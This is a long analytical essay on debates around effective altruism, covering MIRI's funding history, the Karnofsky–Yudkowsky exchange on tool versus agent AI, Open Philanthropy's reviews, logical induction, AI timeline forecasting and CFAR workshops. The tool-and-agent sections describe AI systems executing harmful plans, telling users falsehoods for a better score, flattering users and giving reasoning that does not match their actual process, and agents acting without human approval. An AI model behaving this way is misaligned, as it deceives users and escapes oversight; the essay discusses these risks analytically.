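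The fraud supports Constantin's warning that a movement can give a dishonest person a good reputation if people judge him by the good he promises to do. If Ellison's testimony is accurate, it also shows that someone can use utilitarian reasoning to excuse lying on an enormous scale. But the fraud doesn't support her suspicion that EA organisations deceive donors, because Bankman-Fried hid it from effective altruists too, and many of them lost grants or jobs when FTX collapsed. One donor's case also can't show how common his reasoning was, since plenty of people commit fraud without any theory of ethics. A full account of what EA leaders had heard about him, and what they told others while they were taking his money, would test her complaint much better.

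## Was MIRI's research worth funding?

The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, was trying to prevent a disaster that might be decades away, so donors had much less to judge it by than they had for a malaria charity, whose nets they could count. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) mentions several requests from donors for an opinion of the institute, though its writer then knew the institute only from two blogs and a conversation with its president, Vassar.

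Karnofsky gave a full answer in May 2012, after reading most of what the institute had published and talking at length with its supporters. He advised people not to donate. He suggested that anyone determined to reduce the risk of human extinction could put money in a donor-advised fund, which holds gifts until the donor picks a charity, and wait for a better option. Dario Amodei and Tuna were among those who commented on his draft. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and the institute sent him fewer than 14,000.

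### A well-meant goal

The institute wanted to build, or help others build, what it called Friendly AI, a machine far cleverer than any human, with goals that were good for humanity. Its researchers pictured the machine as maximising a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. If the rule left out something people care about, the machine might sacrifice it for a slightly higher score, so the researchers hoped to prove the rule was safe before anyone switched the machine on.

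Karnofsky thought this would be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof and found no mistake, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. The proof might use the wrong definition of safety, or the programmers might have chosen values with terrible consequences that nobody foresaw. The machine's model of the world might also be wrong in ways that became obvious only after it had begun to change things. In his experience, complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and correct their errors.

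Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and suggested more ways it could fail. But he expected somebody to build powerful AI anyway, and thought a poor chance of making it safe was better than none. In his view, Karnofsky's objection mattered only if there was a safer alternative. Karnofsky replied that there might be one that nobody had thought of yet.

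The 90 per cent figure was a guess, and Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for it. His objection is still a good one against a group that plans to launch such a machine, since the institute itself believed a small error could be fatal. It has less force against a group that only studies the problem, because that research doesn't require launching a machine.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of software, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes by distance and traffic and shows the driver the best one. If she dislikes it, she can ask for another. The program doesn't steer the car or gain anything by tricking her. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the best-scoring plan itself. The LessWrong post *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering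 and produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, whereas someone using a tool could read the list and reject that plan.

Karnofsky had sketched the idea of AI as a tool in a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. He described a short program that works out what the user wants, predicts and scores the result of each possible action, and reports the best action to the user in its last line. A programmer who wanted an agent would replace that line with one that carried the action out. Nearly all the software Karnofsky knew could run as a tool, so he expected the same of advanced AI. People could then use it to work out how to build safe agents, which might make the institute's theories obsolete.

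Yudkowsky answered that most of the difficulty lay in the rest of the program. No computer can examine every possible action, so the program needs shortcuts for finding plans, and those shortcuts affect what it suggests. It also has to explain its plans to users who may be unable to check them. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they may have to trust it.

Programmers could tell the machine to explain itself well, but then they would have to define a good explanation. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself. The prediction was correct, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the programmers scored the machine only on results, it might tell him something false because believing it would lead to a better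 result.

He also denied that the institute had been negligent. Leading AI researchers had proposed many different solutions, and he couldn't find any researcher who thought tool AI was the obvious one. Plenty of software, such as trading programs and the stability control in a car, also acts without human approval. He argued that any design would need specialists who could see how it might go wrong, and that the institute existed to employ them. This is a reason to fund specialists, but it doesn't show that the institute's staff were good ones.

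Tallinn warned that even a machine that only answers questions becomes dangerous if somebody connects it to a program that keeps asking it what to do next and carries out the answers. Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky concluded that he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions about a technology nobody had built, and he saw no clear way to settle the disagreement.

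### How tool AI turned out

The first AI systems that could discuss almost any subject were closer to Karnofsky's picture than to the institute's. Engineers trained language models such as the one behind ChatGPT to predict text and then to give answers that people liked. They tested the models on many users and corrected faults as they found them, without writing down a utility function for human values. Karnofsky had also guessed that programmers would find it hard to separate an AI's intelligence from its helpfulness, and a chatbot that misunderstands what its user wants does seem both stupid and unhelpful. An EA Forum commenter who reread his post in 2023 thought it had described the AI of the time fairly well.

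Companies then turned these models into agents, using much the same method Tallinn had warned about. A simple program runs the command the model generates, returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next command. Developers now also train models on long tasks and reward them for finishing. Today's leading systems write and run software, use websites and work for hours on one job, often without anybody approving each step.

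Many of these products can ask for permission before they act, which puts them partly in Karnofsky's tool mode. But users can often turn the requests off, and someone who has approved forty harmless commands probably won't read the next one carefully. Waiting for approval also slows the work down. Karnofsky's critics were right that people would turn tools into agents. Branwen argued in 2016 that they would do so to avoid such delays, and because an agent can learn more by choosing what to try.

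Karnofsky was also wrong to expect that users could see how a tool scored its options. A language model produces its answers through billions of calculations, without producing a readable list of scored plans. It can write out its reasoning, but this doesn't always match what produced the answer. Models trained to please people also learn to flatter them, so even a model that only talks may have been rewarded for misleading its user.

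MIRI was better at predicting AI agents than how people would build them. Yudkowsky wanted experts who could look at an AI's equations and see what it would try to do. A language model's equations are fairly simple, but most of its behaviour comes from the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can yet read those well enough to tell what the model will try to do.

### How many things had to be true?

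Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's work would matter only if several uncertain predictions all came true. AI would have to improve in a sudden jump, so that people couldn't learn from earlier versions. Its designers would also have to give it explicit goals, and a theory worked out decades earlier would still have to fit the machine they built. If there were four such conditions, each independent and 70 per cent likely, the chance of all four holding would be only 24 per cent. Karnofsky thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anybody used the internet.

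Muehlhauser replied that the case for worrying about AI needed far less. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research can improve the odds that they do. Since the research could take a long time, people should start early. He didn't think the argument required a sudden jump in intelligence, although progress might still be fast because programmers can copy software, so one capable AI could soon become billions.

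This is a good defence of working on AI risk, and Muehlhauser was right that it still holds if a particular theory fails. It is much less useful as a reason to fund the institute. Karnofsky pointed out that donors can judge a group with a narrow task by whether it produces the promised results. If a group says it will do whatever reduces the danger, donors have to trust its judgement, so they need better evidence that its staff are exceptional. Wei Dai asked him what achievements would be enough, and how likely such an organisation was to appear if donors kept their money in funds. Those were reasonable questions, because waiting for a better charity also has disadvantages.

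### The organisation's record

Karnofsky's other complaints were about how the institute was run. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a LessWrong thread about this part of his post, reproduces them in full. The institute had few impressive endorsements, and two well-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, didn't seem to share its specific views. It published little for the size of its staff, who spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. It believed its people were unusually rational but hadn't tested this by aiming for achievements outsiders would recognise. He was also bothered by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

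Muehlhauser had read the post before publication and already agreed with most of the complaints about past competence. He listed the improvements since he arrived in September 2011, including a strategic plan. He said things had begun to improve earlier, and gave a colleague hired in 2009 much of the credit for tighter control of the bank accounts. Many of the newer changes came straight from a beginners' guide to running nonprofits. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

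Muehlhauser disagreed with Karnofsky about rationality, which he called a weak predictor of success. He wrote that someone who wants to succeed in life would do better to inherit a billion dollars. Karnofsky thought rationality was a strong predictor among people as privileged as the institute's supporters. Muehlhauser also defended the time spent on writing and events. He argued that the institute needed millions of dollars a year and some outstanding mathematicians before it could start serious research, and that it first had to find people who cared about the problem.

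Two former employees had stolen the money. By 2012 the institute had won court judgments against both, but had recovered only several thousand dollars. Yudkowsky said the board had known that donors would punish the institute for reporting the theft. The board reported it anyway, partly because embezzlers often move from one nonprofit to another when their victims keep quiet. Reporting the theft was honourable, but a reader's friend who studied accounting still wouldn't donate to a group that had never had an outside audit.

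One commenter worried that people who had ignored basic books on management might also be ignoring basic knowledge when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Yudkowsky answered that managing a nonprofit and finding good mathematical problems are different skills, and that he had never claimed to be good at managing people. He was right that the skills are different, but a donor who couldn't follow the mathematics had to judge MIRI mostly by how it handled ordinary work.

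### How readers received the post

Karnofsky's post soon became the highest-voted post ever published on LessWrong, ahead of Yudkowsky's essays. Muehlhauser took this as evidence that the site wasn't a cult that suppressed dissent. But the institute's leaders had welcomed the post, so their followers could praise it without defying anyone.

Readers disagreed about whether the post on MIRI's record told them anything new. One said its points had been "bubbling beneath the surface" for a long time and that everybody should already have known not to donate. Another said they had often heard the opposite on LessWrong and found the post very persuasive.

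Some readers liked the replies less. Wei Dai thought Muehlhauser's long list of improvements could make it sound as if the institute was proud of no longer being incompetent. Muehlhauser said he was embarrassed by the past and had meant to show how fast things were changing. One supporter thought slightly less of the institute after reading Yudkowsky's reply because one argument in it seemed so bad.

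In 2013 MIRI began to concentrate on mathematical research, which gave donors a clearer task to judge it by. In *01 16 2014 conversation on existential risk*, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) were still trying to establish what Karnofsky thought. He preferred to talk about global catastrophes in general and saw no sharp line between those and disasters that threaten human extinction. Muehlhauser went to work for Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy in 2015.

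### Open Philanthropy's review

By 2016 Karnofsky had become much more worried about AI, and Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff found MIRI's research hard to judge, so they asked eight academics and several of their own technical advisers to review some of its recent papers. The staff concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. They also thought, with less confidence, that its research programme had little potential to reduce the danger from AI compared with other work they might fund, though some of the advisers thought a version of the programme could be valuable.

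They summarized one discussion with the advisers by comparing the papers to what a clever graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. This was a poor result for MIRI, which had several researchers and had been working on the subject for years.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, despite stating strong reservations about the research. MIRI had taken the risk from AI seriously long before most people did and helped bring others into the field. In 2012, Muehlhauser had cited similar achievements as a reason to donate, but Karnofsky hadn't found them sufficient.

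The most favourable review came the following year, when an outstanding machine learning researcher, whom Open Philanthropy didn't name, wrote very positively about a new MIRI result called logical induction. Most of the advisers remained sceptical, but Open Philanthropy now thought there was a real chance that MIRI's unusual approach would prove extremely valuable, and it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it was less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's methods over everyone else's.

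One expert's enthusiasm can be a good reason to fund research that many other experts doubt. If a project has a 5 per cent chance of being worth a hundred times its cost, its expected value is five times its cost, even though most reviewers will correctly predict that it fails. But the funder has to distinguish a 5 per cent chance from a one in ten thousand chance, and a single favourable review isn't enough to do that.

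### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Soares and Taylor, published the result in September 2016. It concerns how to hold sensible opinions about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from her beliefs. If she knows the definition of pi, she is supposed to know every digit. A real person who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit would probably give each possible digit a 10 per cent chance.

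"Logical Induction" describes a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is proved, so its price works as a probability. Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in claims that some distant digit of pi is a 7. A trader can sell one share for each digit, forever. About one digit in ten will be a 7, so she pays out an average of 10 cents a share and makes 20 cents. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

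Garrabrant and his colleagues described a program that does this and proved that it has many good properties. Its prices settle over time and end up consistent with one another. It learns to recognise patterns among claims long before it can prove the claims. It also makes reasonable estimates of its own future beliefs, which interested MIRI because an AI that improves itself would have to decide whether to trust its later versions.

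The program is far too slow to be useful because it has to consider an ever-growing list of possible trading strategies. The proofs establish what happens eventually but not how long that takes, so a system could satisfy the definition and still give absurd answers for the first million years.

MIRI's defenders don't expect anybody to run it. They point to Claude Shannon, who explained in 1950 how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess, 47 years before a computer beat the world champion in a match. Knowing what a perfect solution looks like can help people find a practical one. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a fictional dialogue about engineers who want to send a rocket to the moon before they understand gravity.

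Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed case for doubting the value of MIRI's research in 2017. He expected advanced AI to learn how to reason from examples, much as it learns other skills, so its builders might never need an exact theory of reasoning. He also thought MIRI had persuaded surprisingly few AI researchers that its work would help. Later systems support his first point. Companies have trained language models, without using logical induction, to write difficult proofs, and ten years after the logical induction paper, none of the leading models depends on it.

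Logical induction is a contribution to the theory of reasoning, and the 2016 reviewers might have judged MIRI's work more favorably if they had seen it. But Shannon's paper also described shortcuts that made chess programs practical, and nobody has found similar shortcuts that make logical induction useful for controlling a language model.

### Private research and a change of plan

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private. The year before, it had started several projects looking for ways to build AI that its makers could understand better than they understood neural networks. MIRI feared that successful ideas might also help other people build dangerous AI sooner, so it would publish a result only if someone specifically decided to release it. Taylor later complained about the effect of this secrecy on staff. The secrecy also meant that donors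 could no longer look at the work.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $2.7 million more in 2019. In April 2020 it made its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million over two years, part of which came from another donor. A committee of people involved in effective altruism chose the amounts. The 2020 grant was fifteen times as large as the 2016 grant, which had followed months of reviews by outside experts, and it partly funded research that outsiders couldn't read.

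That December, MIRI announced that the private research had largely failed. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares had enough hope in it to keep it as the main project. Charities rarely admit failure this plainly, and MIRI deserves credit for it. But it published little of the work itself, so other researchers couldn't learn much about which ideas to avoid or judge whether MIRI had given up on a good one.

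MIRI spent the next few years looking for a better plan. In late 2021 Yudkowsky told a group of researchers that the situation looked "incredibly grim". MIRI then gave up on finding a technical solution in time and turned to public campaigning. The team still doing the mathematical work left in 2024.

By MIRI's own account, its research didn't produce a way to make advanced AI safe. The early donations may still have been reasonable, since few people were studying the problem and a small chance of success might have justified a few million dollars. The larger gifts after 2018 are harder to defend, because donors had less evidence about the research than before.

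MIRI's influence is harder to measure and may have done harm as well as good. It persuaded many researchers and donors to take the danger of AI seriously, including some who later funded or ran much larger safety programmes. It also made powerful AI sound possible and important to people who wanted to build it. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the technology, by interesting people in it, helping the AI company DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was a critic of Altman's, which is a reason to treat this claim with caution, but DeepMind's founders did meet Thiel, one of their first investors, through MIRI's annual conference.

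Moskovitz's recent $10 million gift will mostly pay for MIRI's campaign, so the old reviews of its mathematics are little help in judging whether he spent the money well. Outsiders can judge a campaign more easily than secret research, because they can read the book and the draft treaty and ask legislators whether MIRI's staff changed their minds. So far no major government has adopted the worldwide halt that MIRI wants.

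## Were short AI timelines a scam?

In July 2019, eight months after MIRI made most of its research private, Taylor published *The AI Timelines Scam*. AI timelines are estimates of when somebody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Taylor had told a colleague about an organisation that expected AGI within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, in case they helped someone build it sooner. The colleague called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation. She didn't name the organisation, but a reader on the EA Forum guessed it was MIRI, where Taylor used to work.

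### Reasons to predict an early date

Taylor argued that people who promise quick results raise more money. Her example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union later promised the project about a billion euros. By 2019 nobody had simulated a human brain.

Fear of falling behind also encourages people to predict that AI will arrive soon. In 1982 Japan began the Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million over a decade trying to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and the US Defense Department started its own programme. The Japanese project missed most of its goals. In conversations about AI risk, people similarly told Taylor that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI carelessly, so careful people had to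 build it first and discuss their plans in private. Exaggerating such a threat gives people a reason to ask for money and an excuse to build dangerous AGI themselves.

She also compared this to the "missile gap", the false belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. She called the gap a lie by the US Air Force. One reader checked her source and found that it described bad intelligence that politicians exploited, which is closer to what she thought was happening in AI.

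Taylor's last piece of evidence was how AI researchers treated their critics. They had shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked the field in 1965. Her modern example was Gary Marcus, a psychologist who wrote about the limits of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a great deal of data. In 2018 Marcus shared an article in which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the method, seemed to agree with him that deep learning needed to get better at reasoning. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, answered that Marcus couldn't claim credit for distinguishing reasoning from pattern recognition. Taylor took this as an admission that Marcus was right, even though Lipton was still scolding him for saying so.

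She ended with a list of things she was not claiming. She did not deny that:

- deep learning was a major advance and could change the world a great deal within 20 years
- AGI might arrive within 20 years, and some researchers might have private evidence that it would, although she thought this unlikely
- AGI would matter enormously in the long run
- people with the right expertise should judge the technical arguments on their merits

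She claimed that social pressures distort forecasts, mainly towards early dates, though she did not think that most of the people involved were consciously lying. She cited a survey in which 73 per cent of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

The list makes her argument much more reasonable than her title, but also hard to refute, because AGI could arrive in 2030 without contradicting anything on the list.

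### Pressure to predict a late date

Several of the most famous AI researchers were telling the public that AGI was far away, and one LessWrong commenter listed statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The commenter thought many researchers feared another "AI winter", a collapse in funding after people promise too much, so a distant date sounded more respectable. Another reader suggested that the most convenient opinion for a researcher was that AGI was unrealistic but narrower AI would be very useful. That opinion makes the research sound important without requiring anyone to worry about a disaster.

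Lipton also replied that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context. He agreed with many of her points and thought some people were using AGI irresponsibly, either to defraud others or because they believed in it almost religiously. But he considered himself more sceptical about AGI than Marcus, who sometimes spoke "rosily" of it arriving fairly soon. Taylor apologised and added a link to his reply.

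This badly weakened her best modern example, because Lipton wasn't protecting a belief in early AGI from a sceptic. Another reader pointed out that researchers had attacked Dreyfus because they thought AGI was close and he was wrong, whereas they seemed to be attacking Marcus for implying that anyone serious thought it was close. Taylor answered that some people clearly did think so, and she was right about the executives.

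The history of AI is also less one-sided than her examples suggest. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that the greatest hype came between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was more about commercially useful programs than human-level AI. So although the Fifth Generation project is good evidence that rivalry attracts money, it is poorer evidence that people keep predicting AGI too soon.

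Alexander objected that the people he knew who expected AGI soon mostly worked at nonprofits, so the incentives of technology companies didn't explain their views. Someone replied that nonprofits and universities also have reasons to exaggerate, because people who fear a new technology will want expert advice about it. That is plausible for MIRI, whose appeals would sound less urgent if AGI were a century away.

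But the largest funder in the field did not favour the shortest timelines. Yudkowsky complains in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's forecasts were too long and controlled the funding. His main example is a 2020 report by Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median estimate of about 30 years. He recalls that the leaders who disagreed with her mostly expected AGI even later. If he is right, an organisation that wanted Open Philanthropy's money had little reason to predict AGI within ten years.

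Some early dates for AGI were planning assumptions rather than forecasts. A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, noted that people may sensibly plan for AGI to arrive early even if they think it will probably arrive late. For example, a researcher might give it a 20 per cent chance of arriving within ten years but spend most of her time preparing for that case, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. She would mislead donors only if she told them that the world had ten years left. Someone replied that the researcher should estimate the probabilities before deciding which case to plan for, and keep her estimates separate from her plans.

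### Can secret reasons be good ones?

The MIRI employee also defended some secrecy, arguing that physicists who privately suspected in the 1930s that an atomic bomb was possible would have been wise not to discuss it openly. Similarly, if someone expects AGI soon because two existing techniques would work well together, announcing this might lead another researcher to combine them.

A forecast of short AI timelines can be revealing even if the forecaster gives no reasons. One commenter told a story about the Space Shuttle, which the United States said would save money, although the figures didn't support this. Soviet planners assumed the Americans had a secret use for it and built a copy. There was no secret use, but if there had been, the Soviets could probably have found it by asking themselves what the Americans knew.

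These are good reasons to keep some ideas private. But an organisation with no such ideas could give the same reasons, so a donor who hears them has learned little. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an organisation has good private evidence. If it does, it will certainly say so, and if it doesn't, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will claim to anyway. Hearing the claim should raise her estimate to about 33 per cent. Taylor's colleague was too quick to call the claim a lie, but the donor would be foolish to rely on it.

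Another commenter proposed, as a compromise, that an organisation publish its forecast and state how much of it rested on private reasons. For example, it might say that AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and that 40 per cent of its case comes from technical ideas it won't share and the rest from evidence anyone can examine, such as how long similar technologies took to develop.

The percentage is hard to interpret, because people don't usually weigh their reasons so exactly. An organisation could help donors more by publishing two forecasts, one with its private reasons and one without. If the chance by 2040 were 50 per cent with them and 40 per cent without, a donor could ignore the private reasons. If it were 50 per cent and 5 per cent, she would know that the organisation was mostly asking her to trust it.

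Taylor suggested that someone trusted by both sides look at the private reasons, but the MIRI employee wondered whether many people were trusted that widely. The commenters noticed that an idea is less dangerous to publish if it is likely to be wrong, since a wrong idea won't help anyone build AGI. By that reasoning, MIRI may have been too cautious about the private research projects it later gave up on, though it couldn't have known this in 2018.

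Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, agreed with Taylor that researchers had a strong incentive to predict early dates. He added that he thought AGI might well come soon but wouldn't explain why, saying his reasons were too complicated to put into a few words. He cheerfully admitted that this was exactly what she was criticising. Complicated reasons are less worrying than secret ones, because their author or somebody else can still write them down later.

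### What AI has done since 2019

AI has improved much faster than Taylor expected. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their progress on tasks that skilled people have also attempted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the system has an even chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security.

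GPT-2, which OpenAI announced a few months before Taylor's post, had a time horizon of 2 seconds. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 21,600 times as long as GPT-2's, which amounts to more than 14 doublings in seven years.

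METR can no longer measure the best systems well. It added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May with a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer, so few are hard enough to test a very capable system.

A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI system can do any job for 12 hours. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 falls to about an hour if it has to succeed four times out of five rather than half the time. METR also points out that its tasks are self-contained and easy to score, whereas most jobs involve other people and unwritten knowledge. In one comparison, maintainers of real software projects rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests.

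In an exchange with Christiano, Taylor gave her own technical reason for expecting AGI to take longer. She was 99 per cent sure that the number of simulated lifetimes needed to train a human-level AI would be more than 10,000 times the number of games that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had needed to master Go. Christiano put the chance nearer to 50 per cent and thought her estimate was mostly guesswork. Taylor replied that acting sensibly in the world over about a month was much harder to learn than one game.

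A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, or 14 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons* calculated early this year that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. They would reach a month about 14 months after Claude Opus 4.6 at the faster rate, and in roughly two and a half years at the slower one. But these projections are for neat software tasks, and Taylor was talking about acting in the world, where METR has measured much less.

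### How Constantin and Taylor changed their minds

Constantin had also commented on Taylor's post in 2019. She thought AI professionals were carefully managing the hype. She predicted that the public would soon turn against AI and that worthwhile research would lose its funding. "Everyone savvy knows this will happen," she wrote. Investors have since put far more money into AI.

Six years later Constantin replied to her own comment, saying she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects. She said that whatever their incentives, people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that everyone else was underrating it. She still thought some of them made bad arguments and were too eager to reduce human thought to whatever machines could already do.

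Taylor agreed she had underestimated progress and said Christiano had got it about right. But she didn't accept that hyperbole could be "correct". She said the people around her in about 2017 had expected more than useful AI within 20 years. They had expected a machine that would rapidly improve itself and take over the world soon after someone built it. She still doesn't expect that by 2037. A former MIRI employee also remembers taking Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from almost useless to unstoppable within days, weeks or months.

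So far AI has improved quickly but over several years, and people could use and study many products along the way. That counts against the most dramatic version of the forecast, though a sudden jump could still come later. Taylor's defence is fair, but in her post she attacked forecasts of AGI in general, including those of business executives who probably weren't thinking of such a machine.

The executives' ten-year period ends in 2029, so nobody can judge their answer yet. Judging it may be hard even then, because people disagree about what counts as AGI. Taylor mocked one definition that depends on AI earning $100 billion.

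### Recent forecasts

Experts still disagree by decades. Dario Amodei has suggested that AI might surpass nearly all people at nearly everything within two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a century. A researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and said that most people in the field expected it much sooner. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median only three years away.

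Surveys of experts may be less informative than they seem. A commenter on the EA Forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* warned that small changes in a survey's design can greatly change its results.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are among the best-known current sceptics. They accept that AI could transform the economy, but expect this to take decades, partly because a tool that does well in tests can still be slow to change how people work. If AI could instantly do a fifth of a researcher's job, she would finish only 25 per cent more work in the same time, because she would still have to do the other four-fifths herself. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about their argument, says that "decades" would have sounded fast to most people before ChatGPT.

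Other critics rely on arguments about bias. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer suggests distrusting the impulse to believe that we live in the most important time in history. This is a good warning, but people had the same impulse before the invention of the atomic bomb. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts a financial crash far larger than the collapse of FTX, and hopes that it will make effective altruists reconsider. A crash would show that investors had overpaid for AI companies, but not that AGI was far away, just as the crash of 2000 didn't show that few people would use the internet.

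### Being right and being honest

A forecaster can be right for bad reasons. Suppose a fundraiser tells donors every year that AGI is ten years away because this brings in the most money. If AGI arrives ten years after one of her appeals, that appeal was correct, but she still misled her donors about why they should believe it. Another forecaster who studies the evidence carefully and predicts 40 years might be badly wrong without misleading anyone. AI's progress since 2019 therefore can't show that the people who predicted it were honest. It does show that Taylor was wrong to treat their forecasts as so unlikely that deception was the best explanation.

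Some people had published good reasons for expecting rapid progress. Branwen argues that deep learning was easy to predict for anyone who accepted that large neural networks would become intelligent given enough computing power. A few researchers, including Hans Moravec and Ilya Sutskever, had believed this when most experts thought it absurd. Readers could check their argument against each new system without having to trust claims based on secret information.

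There is also some evidence that forecasters influence one another. Cotra later shortened her timeline and said this was largely because she had thought more and talked to people, rather than because of events. Someone writing on Alexander's later blog found it slightly suspicious that her estimate had moved in the same direction as the opinions around her. But she had published her original reasoning and explained the change, so readers could judge it.

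Yudkowsky was less willing to give dates. He wrote that naming particular years harmed clear thinking, though he said publicly that Cotra's estimate was too long. One commenter thought it bad manners for him to criticise people who had made clear predictions when he hadn't made any himself. He was right about the direction, but without a date or a probability, nobody can measure how close he came.

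In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, Internet of Bugs complains more broadly that people who predict disaster move the date whenever they are wrong. Its example is *AI 2027*, a scenario whose authors later said they expected events to take longer. This is a poor example, because they announced the change and readers can still judge them by the earlier date. The complaint is fairer when applied to people who only ever say "soon".

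Brooks makes his own forecasts easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about technology, giving an earliest date, a latest date or both. For anything he didn't expect before 2050, he wrote "not in my lifetime". Each year he publicly marks which predictions were right.

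## Did CFAR make people more rational, or recruit them for work on AI risk?

Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about the dangers of AI and often dismissed them. In 2011 Salamon, who worked at MIRI, volunteered to look for a solution, according to an account quoted in *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. CFAR began the next year, offering workshops on reasoning in general. Critics say that CFAR never showed that its workshops improved anyone's reasoning, and that it used the workshops to find people for work on AI risk.

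### What a workshop taught

CFAR's staff took "trigger-action plans" from academic research, adapted other techniques from outside practices, and invented some themselves. Someone using a trigger-action plan decides in advance what she will do when a particular thing happens, such as taking her pill when she puts the kettle on.

In double crux, a technique CFAR invented, two people who disagree each look for a belief that would change their mind if it turned out to be false. Suppose Maria wants the city to build a cycle lane on the high street and Tom doesn't. Maria realises that she wants the lane because she expects it to reduce accidents, and would drop the idea if it didn't. Tom realises that he opposes it because he expects drivers to hit more cyclists when they turn across it, and would support it if accidents would fall. Both opinions depend on whether the lane would reduce accidents,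 so they can look up what happened on similar streets instead of arguing about their other reasons.

The method suits people whose opinion rests on one or two beliefs. It is less useful to someone with ten weak reasons, who wouldn't change her mind if only one of them proved false. The exercise is sensible, but that doesn't show that people who practise it at a retreat will reason better a year later.

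### What CFAR measured

In 2012 CFAR ran a randomised trial, admitting some applicants at random and surveying both groups again about a year later. Attendees gained in emotional stability and in confidence that they could solve problems. But the sample was small and CFAR measured many things, which makes it more likely that some of the gains were due to chance. Staff had also interviewed applicants about intellectual topics to score their reasoning, but the scores proved unreliable, so they didn't repeat the interviews afterwards. CFAR also surveyed a comparison group of LessWrong readers. One of them later complained that CFAR had never reported the results, and CFAR agreed that it should have.

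CFAR's own researcher, Keys, ran a larger study, *2015 Longitudinal Study*. He surveyed 196 people shortly before they attended a workshop in 2014 or early 2015, and 135 of them answered again about a year later. The study had no comparison group, because CFAR would have had to turn away people who wanted to attend and make them wait a year.

| Measure | Before | About a year later | Statistically significant? |
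|---|---|---|---|
| How often they found a useful new technique | Every 98 days | Every 59 days | Yes |
| Share of working time when they felt motivated | 56 per cent | 63 per cent | Yes |
| In a romantic relationship | 58 per cent | 67 per cent | Yes |
| How efficiently they thought they worked | 65 per cent | 69 per cent | No |
| Had discussed their own biases in the past week | 56 per cent | 64 per cent | No |
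| Solved a logic puzzle | 34 per cent | 43 per cent | No |

Participants also became somewhat happier and more conscientious, though they didn't earn more or work longer hours. The biggest gain was in how they said they approached projects, for example by planning for obstacles. On that measure, the average participant moved from the middle of the original group to about the 67th percentile.

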